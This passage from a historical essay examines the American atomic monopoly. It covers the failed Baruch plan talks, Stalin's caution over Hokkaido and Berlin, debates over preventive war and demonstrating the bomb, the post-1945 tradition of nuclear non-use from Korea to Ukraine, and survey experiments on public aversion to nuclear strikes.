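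Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch kept the Authority but thought a year's warning was too little security. The plan he put to the UN on 14 June 1946 added punishments for violations such as possessing a bomb, and barred the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. Baruch kept the consultants' sequence of disclosure but made every stage after the first depend on ratification of a treaty. The United States would destroy its bombs only when the system of control was working.

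The ban on vetoes was a poor bargaining position. Punishing a great power would have meant war, and governments ready to fight one could have done so without a vote by invoking the UN Charter's right of self-defence. American negotiators had themselves insisted on a veto in the Charter because they would not let others order American troops into battle. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on arms control, concluded that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

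Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, with all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. Committees would then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

Each country's proposal required the other to act first and bear all the risk while it waited for its rival to follow. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners take over its uranium mines while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before the Soviets had agreed to inspection.

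The Soviets made small concessions. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal from Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, for permanent inspection bodies, and the following year Soviet diplomats accepted periodic visits to declared plants. They still refused to have inspectors stationed in the country and offered almost nothing to address hidden plants. At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949.

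### Why the talks failed

Stalin probably never meant to give up his own bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946, warns against reading the two men's attention to detail as a wish for agreement. They also wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from the monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have stopped work on the bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

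Inspection would also have exposed how weak the Soviet Union was. Few foreigners could travel there in the late 1940s, and Stalin's government treated Western ignorance of its wrecked economy as an asset. Acheson had predicted that the Soviets would not accept a plan that relied mainly on inspectors.

Congress would have made real concessions difficult. Senator Arthur Vandenberg and others repeatedly made Truman promise to release no atomic information before safeguards were in place. The Senate committee handling Baruch's appointment agreed to confirm him without a hearing once he had made the same promise in writing. The Army had also discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, so the bomb was replacing troops. Truman told Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The same month, the Navy was testing atomic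 bombs on ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, publicly cited those tests as evidence that his own government was not seeking an accommodation, and Truman dismissed him.

The spy scandal mattered less than these causes. In early 1946 Canada revealed that a Soviet network had been passing on atomic secrets, and Americans became more protective of theirs and more distrustful of Moscow. But Lilienthal's group was at work when the news broke, and it still recommended disclosure in stages. Congress had been demanding secrecy since December 1945, before the scandal became public.

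The monopoly made disarmament harder because the United States had to give up its bombs while the Soviet Union had to give up its hope of having them, and there was no way to do both at the same moment. Two countries with 50 bombs each could have destroyed them ten at a time. A more generous American offer, with a date for destroying the bombs and no dispute over the veto, would probably have failed too, given what Stalin had already decided. But the Americans never made such an offer, and the terms they did propose let them keep the monopoly until nearly the end of the process, so their proposal is only moderate evidence of restraint.

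### Japan, Berlin and the limits of pressure

The bomb may have affected Soviet behaviour without any treaty. On 16 August 1945 Stalin asked Truman for a Soviet occupation zone in northern Hokkaido, Japan's second-largest island. Truman refused on 18 August. Soviet commanders had a landing ready for 24 August, but Stalin called it off on 22 August, apparently because of the bomb.

In *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, Radchenko argues that the bomb was not what kept Stalin from occupying Hokkaido. He thinks Stalin held back because the island was not part of the bargain he had made with Roosevelt at Yalta in February 1945, and breaking that bargain might have put his other gains in the Far East at risk. In Radchenko's account, the bomb did more to embolden Truman than to deter Stalin. A few months earlier, Truman's War Department had been willing to consider letting the Soviets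 have Hokkaido and even part of the main island.

Events at the London conference of foreign ministers a few weeks later support him. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told Molotov that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov did not give way over Romania or Bulgaria, and Stalin cabled him to show "complete adamancy". Stalin seems to have reasoned that if he yielded once to a country with an atomic monopoly, it would go on making demands.

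Stalin was more careful about actual fighting. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran, two months past the agreed date, after Iran appealed to the United States and the UN. He dropped his demand for shared control of the Turkish Straits when Turkey, Britain and the United States objected. He had other reasons for caution, including the war's damage to the Soviet Union.

In June 1948 Stalin took a bigger risk. The Western powers were about to create a West German state and had announced a new currency for it, and on 24 June the Soviets completed their blockade of the land and water routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside their zone. The Americans had some 50 atomic bombs and the Soviets had none, but this monopoly was not enough to prevent the blockade.

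Avey argues that the monopoly still shaped how Stalin conducted the blockade. Soviet forces made no preparations for a wider war. They did not shoot at the supply aircraft or jam their radar, and Soviet officers kept working alongside Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes. For months food and coal also reached West Berlin from the Soviet zone. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the new German state.

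American signalling seems to have had little effect on the Soviets. In July 1948 the United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but none of these could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets probably knew it. Avey argues that the Soviets did not respond because they already expected the Americans to use the bomb if war broke out. He admits that he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an American nuclear attack while they planned the Berlin blockade. His case rests on what they said about the bomb at other times and on how well their caution fits his theory.

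There is good evidence that the Soviet leadership had a general fear of the American bomb. Gromyko recalled that the Soviet General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to the country's main cities, although Stalin said in public that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. David Holloway judges that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. On that view, the monopoly helped prevent a war over Berlin but also helped bring about the Cold War in which Berlin was a danger.

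### Whether to force the issue

Some people thought the United States should have used its advantage much more forcefully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept Baruch's plan and to be willing to go to war if it kept refusing. He expected the Soviets to give in. For some years he denied having held this view, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview and said that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have his bluff called.

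Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to do so. *Life* magazine recalled after the death of John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, that when others talked of bombing the Russians tomorrow, he asked why not today. He made that remark in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The best-known officer to say such things in public was General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College. He told a reporter the same year that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him.

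Russell's expectation had some basis. The Soviet Union could not strike American territory or interrupt the production of bombs, and American output per head in 1945 was about five times the Soviet level. Stalin himself said after the Soviet test that if it had come a year or a year and a half later, the bomb might have been "tested" on his country.

But the threat would have been hard to carry out. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the Air Force's plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet Union had survived losses ten times as large a few years before. Meanwhile the Red Army could have taken Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect.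 And because the CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to send in inspectors with Stalin's consent or occupy the country to know whether he was keeping a promise to stop work on the bomb.

An ultimatum would also have had to overcome Stalin's habit of becoming more stubborn under pressure. It might have worked in the spring of 1949, when the United States had well over 50 bombs and better-trained crews. In 1946, when it had nine at most, an ultimatum would have been largely a bluff, and Soviet intelligence seems to have known roughly how many there were. Russell's policy therefore had its best chance of working only months before the first Soviet test, and nobody in Washington knew the test was so close.

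It is harder to say why the government never tried preventive war. NSC 68, a review of American strategy written in early 1950, rejected the idea because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviets capitulate or keep them from dominating most of Europe and Asia. Truman's own feelings also mattered. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports Wellerstein's view that Truman detested the weapon and kept control of it partly to prevent its use. Voters had also just demanded that the Army come home, and few senior officials believed that the Soviets meant to start a war.

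American weakness is enough to explain the restraint of 1945 to 1947, when an attack would have failed. By 1949 it explains less, and moral reluctance and the belief that there was plenty of time probably mattered more. The historical record doesn't let us separate the three cleanly, because all of them were reasons not to attack. Truman did not rule out using the bomb in a war that another country started. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use it, and he told his defense secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision but would if necessary. Stalin therefore deserves part of the credit for the peace, because he was careful not to give Truman a reason to use the bomb.

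The United States did not attack while it had the monopoly, although it had some opportunity to do so towards the end. Defenders of the third premise can fairly cite this restraint, but it does not show that another country would have attacked. Stalin's caution towards a stronger opponent is little evidence of how he would have treated a weaker one. With a monopoly, however, he would have lacked one of the American reasons for holding back. The Americans feared losing Western Europe to the Red Army if they used the bomb, whereas Stalin already had the larger army there.

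## Whether the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki discouraged later nuclear use

The fourth premise of the "better us first" argument is that the horror of Hiroshima discouraged later use. If true, this could explain why Truman used no more atomic bombs during the rest of the American monopoly and why no leader has used one since. Before Hiroshima, some of the scientists who built the bomb expected such an effect, while others thought a surprise attack would make the future more dangerous.

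### The dispute of June 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and its scientists began to think about what would come after. Seven of them, including Leo Szilard and led by the refugee physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a memorandum on 11 June. Known as *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), it advised against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not the government believed in international control.

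The Franck Report argued that if the United States government believed in international control of atomic weapons, a surprise attack could ruin the chances of achieving it, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it. The report recommended that the United States instead explode a bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the Allied countries, and offer to give the weapon up if others would. If the government did not believe in control, the report considered an arms race certain and advised hiding the bomb for as long as possible to lengthen the American lead, because rivals would enter the race only reluctantly while they had to guess whether the bomb worked.

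Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, forwarded the memorandum with a covering letter disagreeing with it. He thought the world might not make the sacrifices that lasting security required unless it saw the bomb used in war. James Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that only actual use, with its horrible results, would awaken people to the need to abolish war. Edward Teller hoped for the same reason that combat use would make nuclear peace more likely.

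Stimson asked the physicists Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence for advice. They replied in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It is unclear how hard they had tried. A friend of Lawrence noted on 9 August that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and that the four had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back that it was more like ten minutes. Truman seems never to have heard of the idea of a demonstration.

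*Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that the panel had also changed the question. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the Allies for the sake of arms control, while the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The paper considers two ways of demonstrating the bomb to Japan. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, would have done no damage on land, but the fireball would have faded within about eight seconds and left nothing to inspect. A bomb dropped on a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have felled and burned trees over an area three kilometres wide. Yoshida and von Hippel think the damaged forest might possibly have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the loss of two distant cities did.

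### How the forecasts turned out

Franck's committee was right about the timing of the arms race. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Trinity and a two-stage hydrogen bomb about six years after that, though it took much longer to match the size of the American stockpile.

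This success is weaker evidence against the bombing than it seems. The committee expected the race to begin the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon, whatever form it took, unless governments reached an agreement. An explosion on a desert island in front of Soviet observers would have shown Stalin as surely as Hiroshima did that the bomb worked. The talks on control failed, as the committee feared, but Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb in any case.

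The committee was wrong to doubt that Americans who understood the bomb's effects would support using it first on civilians. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) cites a survey from shortly after the war in which about 86 percent approved of the bombings.

Compton and Conant expected horror at the bombings to bring about a political settlement, but the great powers neither abolished war nor agreed on inspections. Within five years American troops were fighting in Korea. If Hiroshima restrained anyone, it was by making individual leaders reluctant to order another nuclear attack.

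### Truman's hold on the bombs

Truman was the first leader whom the destruction discouraged from using the bomb again. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombings and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman had misunderstood what he was approving, and that the weight of this mistake is the major reason nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since.

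At Stimson's urging, Truman had agreed to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. He then wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Historians have often assumed that he knew this was false. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it, learned only afterwards that Hiroshima was a city, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman was even shown the final strike order. He also said that there are only interpretations on such questions, some more compelling than others.

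Truman acted on his revulsion by keeping the bombs away from the armed forces and giving custody of the stockpile to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency. In July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, his defense secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked him to hand it over. Wellerstein (2025) describes the meeting using the diary of David Lilienthal, who headed the commission. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wipes out women and children, and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Two days later he refused the request. That September he tacitly approved a policy paper that left the decision to use the bomb to the president alone.

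Lilienthal's diary also connects this reluctance to Hiroshima. In May 1948 Truman told Lilienthal that he had given the order for the other bombs and did not want to do that again, "ever". But in public, according to the *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), he said in April 1949 that he "would not hesitate" to make the decision again if the welfare of the United States required it. He may well have meant both, and a president who wanted to deter Stalin could hardly have made the first remark public. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder reminds readers of Wellerstein's book that Truman also started the great expansion of the arsenal.

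Other Americans drew a different lesson from 1945: that the bomb ends wars and saves American lives. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, predicted that public opinion might force a reluctant president to use it, because people would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could have prevented.

### Korea

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested its first only ten months earlier and could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, shows that on the first evening of the war, Truman asked the Air Force's chief of staff whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. The general said they could if they used atomic bombs.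 Truman then ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviets joined the war, and nobody in the room objected.

Two weeks later General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested making atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. The chiefs set the idea aside because they doubted MacArthur's judgement, gave Europe priority, and did not want to use the bomb where it might not be decisive. To show resolve, Truman instead sent bombers to Britain and then to Guam, carrying atomic bombs without their nuclear cores.

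In the summer of 1950, State Department planners thought the United States should consider using the bomb in Korea only if the Soviets or Chinese entered the war and the bomb promised decisive success. In late November, Chinese troops attacked in great numbers. Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues, in a declassified study that the Nautilus Institute put online in 2012, identified the Chinese 66th Army as a suitable target. Friendly intelligence placed it in and around the village of Taechon, where a single bomb on the night of 25 November could have destroyed it as a functioning force. But they rated the intelligence as poor, so the bomb might have hit only a village and empty hills.

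On 30 November Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration, and he seemed to leave the decision to the commander in the field. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, quickly announced that he would fly to Washington. Dingman finds that Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using the bomb in the following weeks. State Department officials had argued earlier that month that using it would shatter unity in the United Nations, lose the United States respect in Asia and risk war with China. One of them, John Emmerson, warned that it would confirm a suspicion that Americans reserved the bomb for Asians, an objection nobody could have made without Hiroshima. Canadian diplomats, in the Department of External Affairs' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), added that it would waste the "ultimate strategic weapon" on an area of secondary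 importance. Even General LeMay, who commanded the bombers, opposed using it in Korea.

Truman came closest to using the bomb again in April 1951. After reports that enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and Soviet submarines were gathering at Vladivostok, he transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force. MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, then received qualified authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if a major air attack came from outside Korea. Dingman thinks domestic politics mattered as much as the enemy, since Truman was about to dismiss the popular MacArthur and needed the Joint Chiefs' support. According to Ross, Wellerstein explains the transfer similarly. The air attack never came, and the bombers went home in June. If Chinese aircraft had bombed the port of Pusan in force that spring, Truman, though he hated the bomb, might have ended the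 tradition of non-use in its sixth year.

Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was much more willing to discuss atomic attacks. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 11 February 1953, he suggested using tactical atomic weapons against Kaesong, a neutral zone of 28 square miles that the enemy had filled with troops. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, called the distinction between atomic and other weapons false and credited the Soviets with establishing it. According to the council's minutes of 31 March, the two men agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, though Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using one for now.

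The soldiers were less sure that the bomb would help. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records a meeting that spring at which General Lawton Collins said that the Communists had dug in along 150 miles of front, and that recent tests proved that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. His own side depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which were ideal targets for a Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons, but he worried that if they proved ineffective in Korea, the stockpile would lose some of its value as a threat.

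By May 1953 the generals thought that any expansion of the war outside Korea would need a considerable number of atomic weapons. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 13 May, Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, raised the main objection, that such a campaign would probably bring in the Soviet Union and make NATO fall to pieces for a time. Eisenhower said that many Europeans thought surrendering to communism was better than a global war, and he did not want to lose them as allies. An armistice in July made the decision unnecessary. Dulles later claimed that a nuclear threat had produced it, but Dingman concludes that the new administration used its nuclear forces even more cautiously than Truman had.

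In these minutes, Eisenhower and Dulles mostly treat moral feeling about the bomb as other people's attitude, which they hoped to change. It still restrained them, because they needed those people as allies. At the end of 1953 Eisenhower told Churchill, who was prime minister again, what he proposed to do if the Communists broke the truce. Churchill had been glad in 1946 that the bomb was in American hands, but he opposed using it even in Korea without the prior consent of the UN allies. According to National Security Council minutes from that time, he was convinced that an American first use would cause worldwide revulsion.

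### From Indochina to Iraq

In the spring of 1954, communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. A Pentagon study group estimated that three small atomic bombs could break the siege. The Army replied that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of troops needed to win the war, and Britain refused to join any intervention. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose quoted Eisenhower as saying he had told an aide that the United States could not use those awful things against Asians twice in less than ten years. If accurate, the quotation is excellent evidence that Hiroshima mattered to him, but Ambrose is now known to have exaggerated the number and length of the interviews it comes from.

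A year later, during a crisis over islands that the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan held near the mainland, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. When China shelled Quemoy, one of those islands, in 1958, American planners considered atomic strikes followed by a pause to see whether the Chinese would stop. Dulles now asked whether the United States should rely on weapons that allied opinion might keep it from using. Eisenhower decided that any American response should begin with conventional weapons. The Navy escorted supply ships to the island, and the shelling tapered off.

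Early in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops were besieging the base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had a small group study the use of atomic weapons. President Johnson's government told him to stop, partly because it feared the press would find out. Freeman Dyson and three other scientists had already examined the question for the Pentagon. They concluded that such weapons would do little against troops moving through forest in small groups, and that American bases would be excellent targets if the Soviets or Chinese gave the other side a few bombs.

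Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell for nuclear options against Iraqi forces. Powell recalled in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division spread out in the desert, and that he had the study of these options destroyed. President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas, but his secretary of state gave the Iraqis a warning vague enough to make them wonder whether the United States would.

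### Why nobody used the bomb

None of these opponents had nuclear weapons at the time, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation cannot explain all the restraint. China, North Korea and North Vietnam did have a nuclear-armed friend in the Soviet Union, and American leaders worried a great deal about a wider war. Iraq had no such protector in 1991, but the United States and its allies could win quickly without nuclear weapons, which is enough to explain why they did not use them.

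Tannenwald thinks that deterrence and military usefulness do not fully explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945. She adds a nuclear taboo, a belief that using the weapons first is wrong, held so strongly that people take it for granted. In her account, the bomb carried no special stigma in 1945. General Groves and the War Department even played down radiation sickness, apparently because they feared that people would compare the bomb to poison gas. The stigma grew out of politics. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The communist-led Stockholm petition of 1950 gathered 500 million signatures for a ban. Soviet diplomats also pushed for a ban for their own reasons, and every year without nuclear use made any future use look more like a breach of a norm. The American government resisted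 most of this, which is Tannenwald's best evidence that the taboo was not just a rule that suited powerful states.

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, prefers to call this restraint a tradition rather than a taboo. In his 2009 book he argues that leaders hold back largely because nuclear use would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. A large enough gain could outweigh these harms. The minutes of 1953 fit Paul's account better than they fit a taboo in the strict sense, because Eisenhower, Dulles and Nitze knew about the prohibition and treated it as a disadvantage to be weighed against the gains. Tannenwald can reply that the taboo was still young, since she dates its consolidation to the years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. She gets some support from 1991, when Bush ruled out nuclear use in advance, even in response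 to a gas attack, though he gave up very little by doing so.

Wellerstein's explanation works best for the years from 1945 to 1951, when Truman repeatedly cited what he had done to Japan as a reason not to do it again. It is weaker for later years, and Ross, who admires the book, notes that it does not trace Truman's influence into later administrations. Eisenhower did not share Truman's feelings, and he and later presidents gave the armed forces custody of most of the weapons. Remorse over Hiroshima also does not explain why Soviet leaders accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, or why Britain risked losing a war to Argentina in 1982 without using them. Even in Korea, it is not certain that civilian custody prevented a nuclear attack. MacArthur told Vandenberg in July 1950 that he saw "a unique use" for the bomb in cutting off Chinese troops, but when the Chinese intervened,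 he advised postponing any nuclear decision.

Most of the restraint after 1953 can be explained without Hiroshima. The bombing plausibly made Truman reluctant to use the bomb again, and made it especially damaging politically to use it in Asia, where most of the proposals arose.

### Russia's threats

Russia's war on Ukraine shows how much of the norm against nuclear use has lasted. When the invasion began in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on special alert. In September he said he was not bluffing, and on 30 September he said the United States had created a precedent by using nuclear weapons on Japan.

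American officials took the danger of Russian nuclear use seriously that autumn, as Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia gave up the city of Kherson in November without using a nuclear weapon. It had reasons of deterrence, reputation and usefulness to hold back. The Americans had warned of catastrophic consequences, Xi Jinping had spoken against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and a few small bombs on scattered troops would have had the same drawbacks that Collins saw in Korea. There is little sign that Putin found nuclear use unthinkable, and in November 2024 he widened the official conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The tradition of non-use survived, but nuclear threats have become much more ordinary than a strong taboo would allow.

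Putin's remark about Japan also shows that a leader can cite Hiroshima in favour of using the bomb. American air planners did so from the start. Their early plans treated the bomb as an additional weapon for destroying cities, as it had been in Japan.

### Poison gas and the bombing of cities

Franck's committee hoped that countries would refrain from using the bomb, as they had with poison gas. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, but in the Second the main armies in Europe kept large stocks of it and did not use it on each other in battle. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The committee cited polls in which Americans disapproved of using gas on Japan even if it would speed up victory. It considered this attitude partly irrational, because it thought gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets.

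The bombing of cities horrified people just as much. On the day Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and several agreed. Within a year Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. On 10 March 1945 American bombers killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in one raid.

Both sides could retaliate with either gas or bombers, so the ability to retaliate does not explain why they held back from using gas but not from bombing cities. Armies had found gas awkward because it depended on the wind and slowed down their own men. Air forces believed that bombing cities would win the war, and some had organised themselves around it. There was also a clear line between using gas and not using it, whereas bombing could spread gradually from a railway yard to the streets around it.

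In August 1945 the atomic bomb resembled city bombing. It seemed to have won a war, an air force wanted it, and Truman announced that it had fallen on a military base. Horror alone might have led to more bombings, as it had after the first air raids on cities. Over the following decade, Truman's refusal to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon like a rifle, the UN's new category of weapons of mass destruction, and the generals' doubts about targets brought its status closer to that of poison gas.

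### If the first use had come later

Wellerstein partly agrees with the scientists who thought it better to use the smaller, cruder bombs on people before the big ones came. Suppose the United States had the bomb in 1945 but did not drop it on cities. In November 1950, a president with some 300 bombs and no memory of Hiroshima would face a Chinese army near Taechon. The public would press him to save American lives, as Allen predicted. If he used one bomb and it killed mostly soldiers, people might conclude that atomic weapons are effective and not so terrible. Commanders would then plan to use them in a war in Europe a few years later, when both sides would have many more.

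If each side in such a war dropped 50 bombs, and each bomb killed as many people as the average of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, between 5.5 and 10.5 million people would die, 50 times the toll of 1945. The two bombings would have prevented more expected deaths than they caused if they lowered the chance of that war by more than two percentage points. For a thermonuclear war that kills 200 million, a reduction of about a tenth of a point would be enough. This does not show that anyone was entitled to kill the people of Hiroshima for the sake of a lesson. And if the bombings instead raised the chance of a thermonuclear war on that scale by a tenth of a point, by setting a precedent or speeding up Stalin's bomb program, they added as many expected deaths as an equal reduction would have prevented.

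The direction of the effect depends on whether leaders could have learned the same lesson with less loss of life. Yoshida and von Hippel doubt that holding back at the end of a brutal war would have created as strong a taboo. Tests might have taught leaders part of the lesson. When Truman heard about the explosions in the Pacific in May 1948, he said that if Stalin and his circle could just see one, there would be no question of another war. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout and caused protests around the world, though the Japanese would hardly have reacted so strongly without Hiroshima. A government that showed the bomb to the world and then publicly declined to use it would also have marked it as a special weapon from the first day, whereas in practice the bomb took years to gain that status.

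On balance, the bombing of Hiroshima probably made later nuclear use less likely in the few years when the habit of non-use was weakest. The evidence is Truman's words and the State Department's worries about Asia, and it would be much weaker if someone else had been president. Any further effect from the destruction of Nagasaki is harder to identify. If Wellerstein is right, Truman learned from it that the Army would keep dropping atomic bombs until he told it to stop.

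## What survey experiments show about aversion to nuclear use

The evidence that Hiroshima restrained American leaders comes mostly from the words of Truman and a few officials. If the bombing also left ordinary people with a deep aversion to nuclear weapons, surveys should show it.

Polls about Hiroshima suggest that Americans have become more averse to nuclear use since 1945. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) compares the answers Americans gave in November 1945 and in 2015. In 1945, 53.5 percent supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 percent wished that Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015, those shares had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent. The share who wanted either a demonstration that hit no city or no use at all had risen from 18.3 to 46 percent.

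But it is easy to condemn the bombing of a country that is now an ally, in a war that ended long ago. Poll respondents also didn't have to choose between the lives of Japanese civilians and American soldiers. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino wondered whether Americans had really changed, or whether the polls were a poor guide to what they would accept in a new war.

### How the experiments work

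In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as how many soldiers will die, and randomly assign each person one version to read. This makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics and everything else, so if one group supports a nuclear strike more often than another, the detail is the likely cause.

Small gaps may still be luck. With 200 people in each of two groups and opinion evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between them is

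1.96 × √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) ≈ 0.098

or about ten percentage points. (The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes.)

Survey experiments are good at measuring how much one detail of a scenario changes support for a nuclear strike, but worse at predicting how many people would support one in a real war. The overall level of support they find depends on the rest of the scenario, which is the same for every group.

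*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) reports the best-known early experiment. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria and that the United States could attack the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

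Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness. That rules out a taboo in the strict sense, which people would keep even when breaking it worked better. But "weak" may understate the aversion, since about half the respondents in the last group would rather accept a 55 percent chance of leaving al-Qaeda with its laboratory than use a nuclear weapon. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies.

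### Hiroshima moved to Iran

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice that Truman's government believed it faced in 1945. In July 2015 the polling company YouGov showed a representative sample of Americans a mock news story, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the story, the United States imposes sanctions on Iran for breaking a nuclear agreement. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. American aircraft destroy Iran's air force and nuclear sites, but Iran refuses to surrender, and an invasion stalls after 10,000 American soldiers die.

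The president now has two options. The army can fight on to Tehran, losing 20,000 more American lives, or aircraft can bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock the government into surrender. In one version, a nuclear bomb kills 100,000 people there; in another, a nuclear attack kills 2 million; and in a third, conventional bombs kill 100,000.

Sixty-seven percent of respondents preferred the conventional bombing to the invasion. When the attack was nuclear, 55.6 percent preferred it if it would kill 100,000 people, and 47.7 percent if it would kill 2 million. Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the attack, even if they would have chosen otherwise. Just over 59 percent approved of the nuclear attack, and approval was about the same whether it would kill 100,000 or 2 million.

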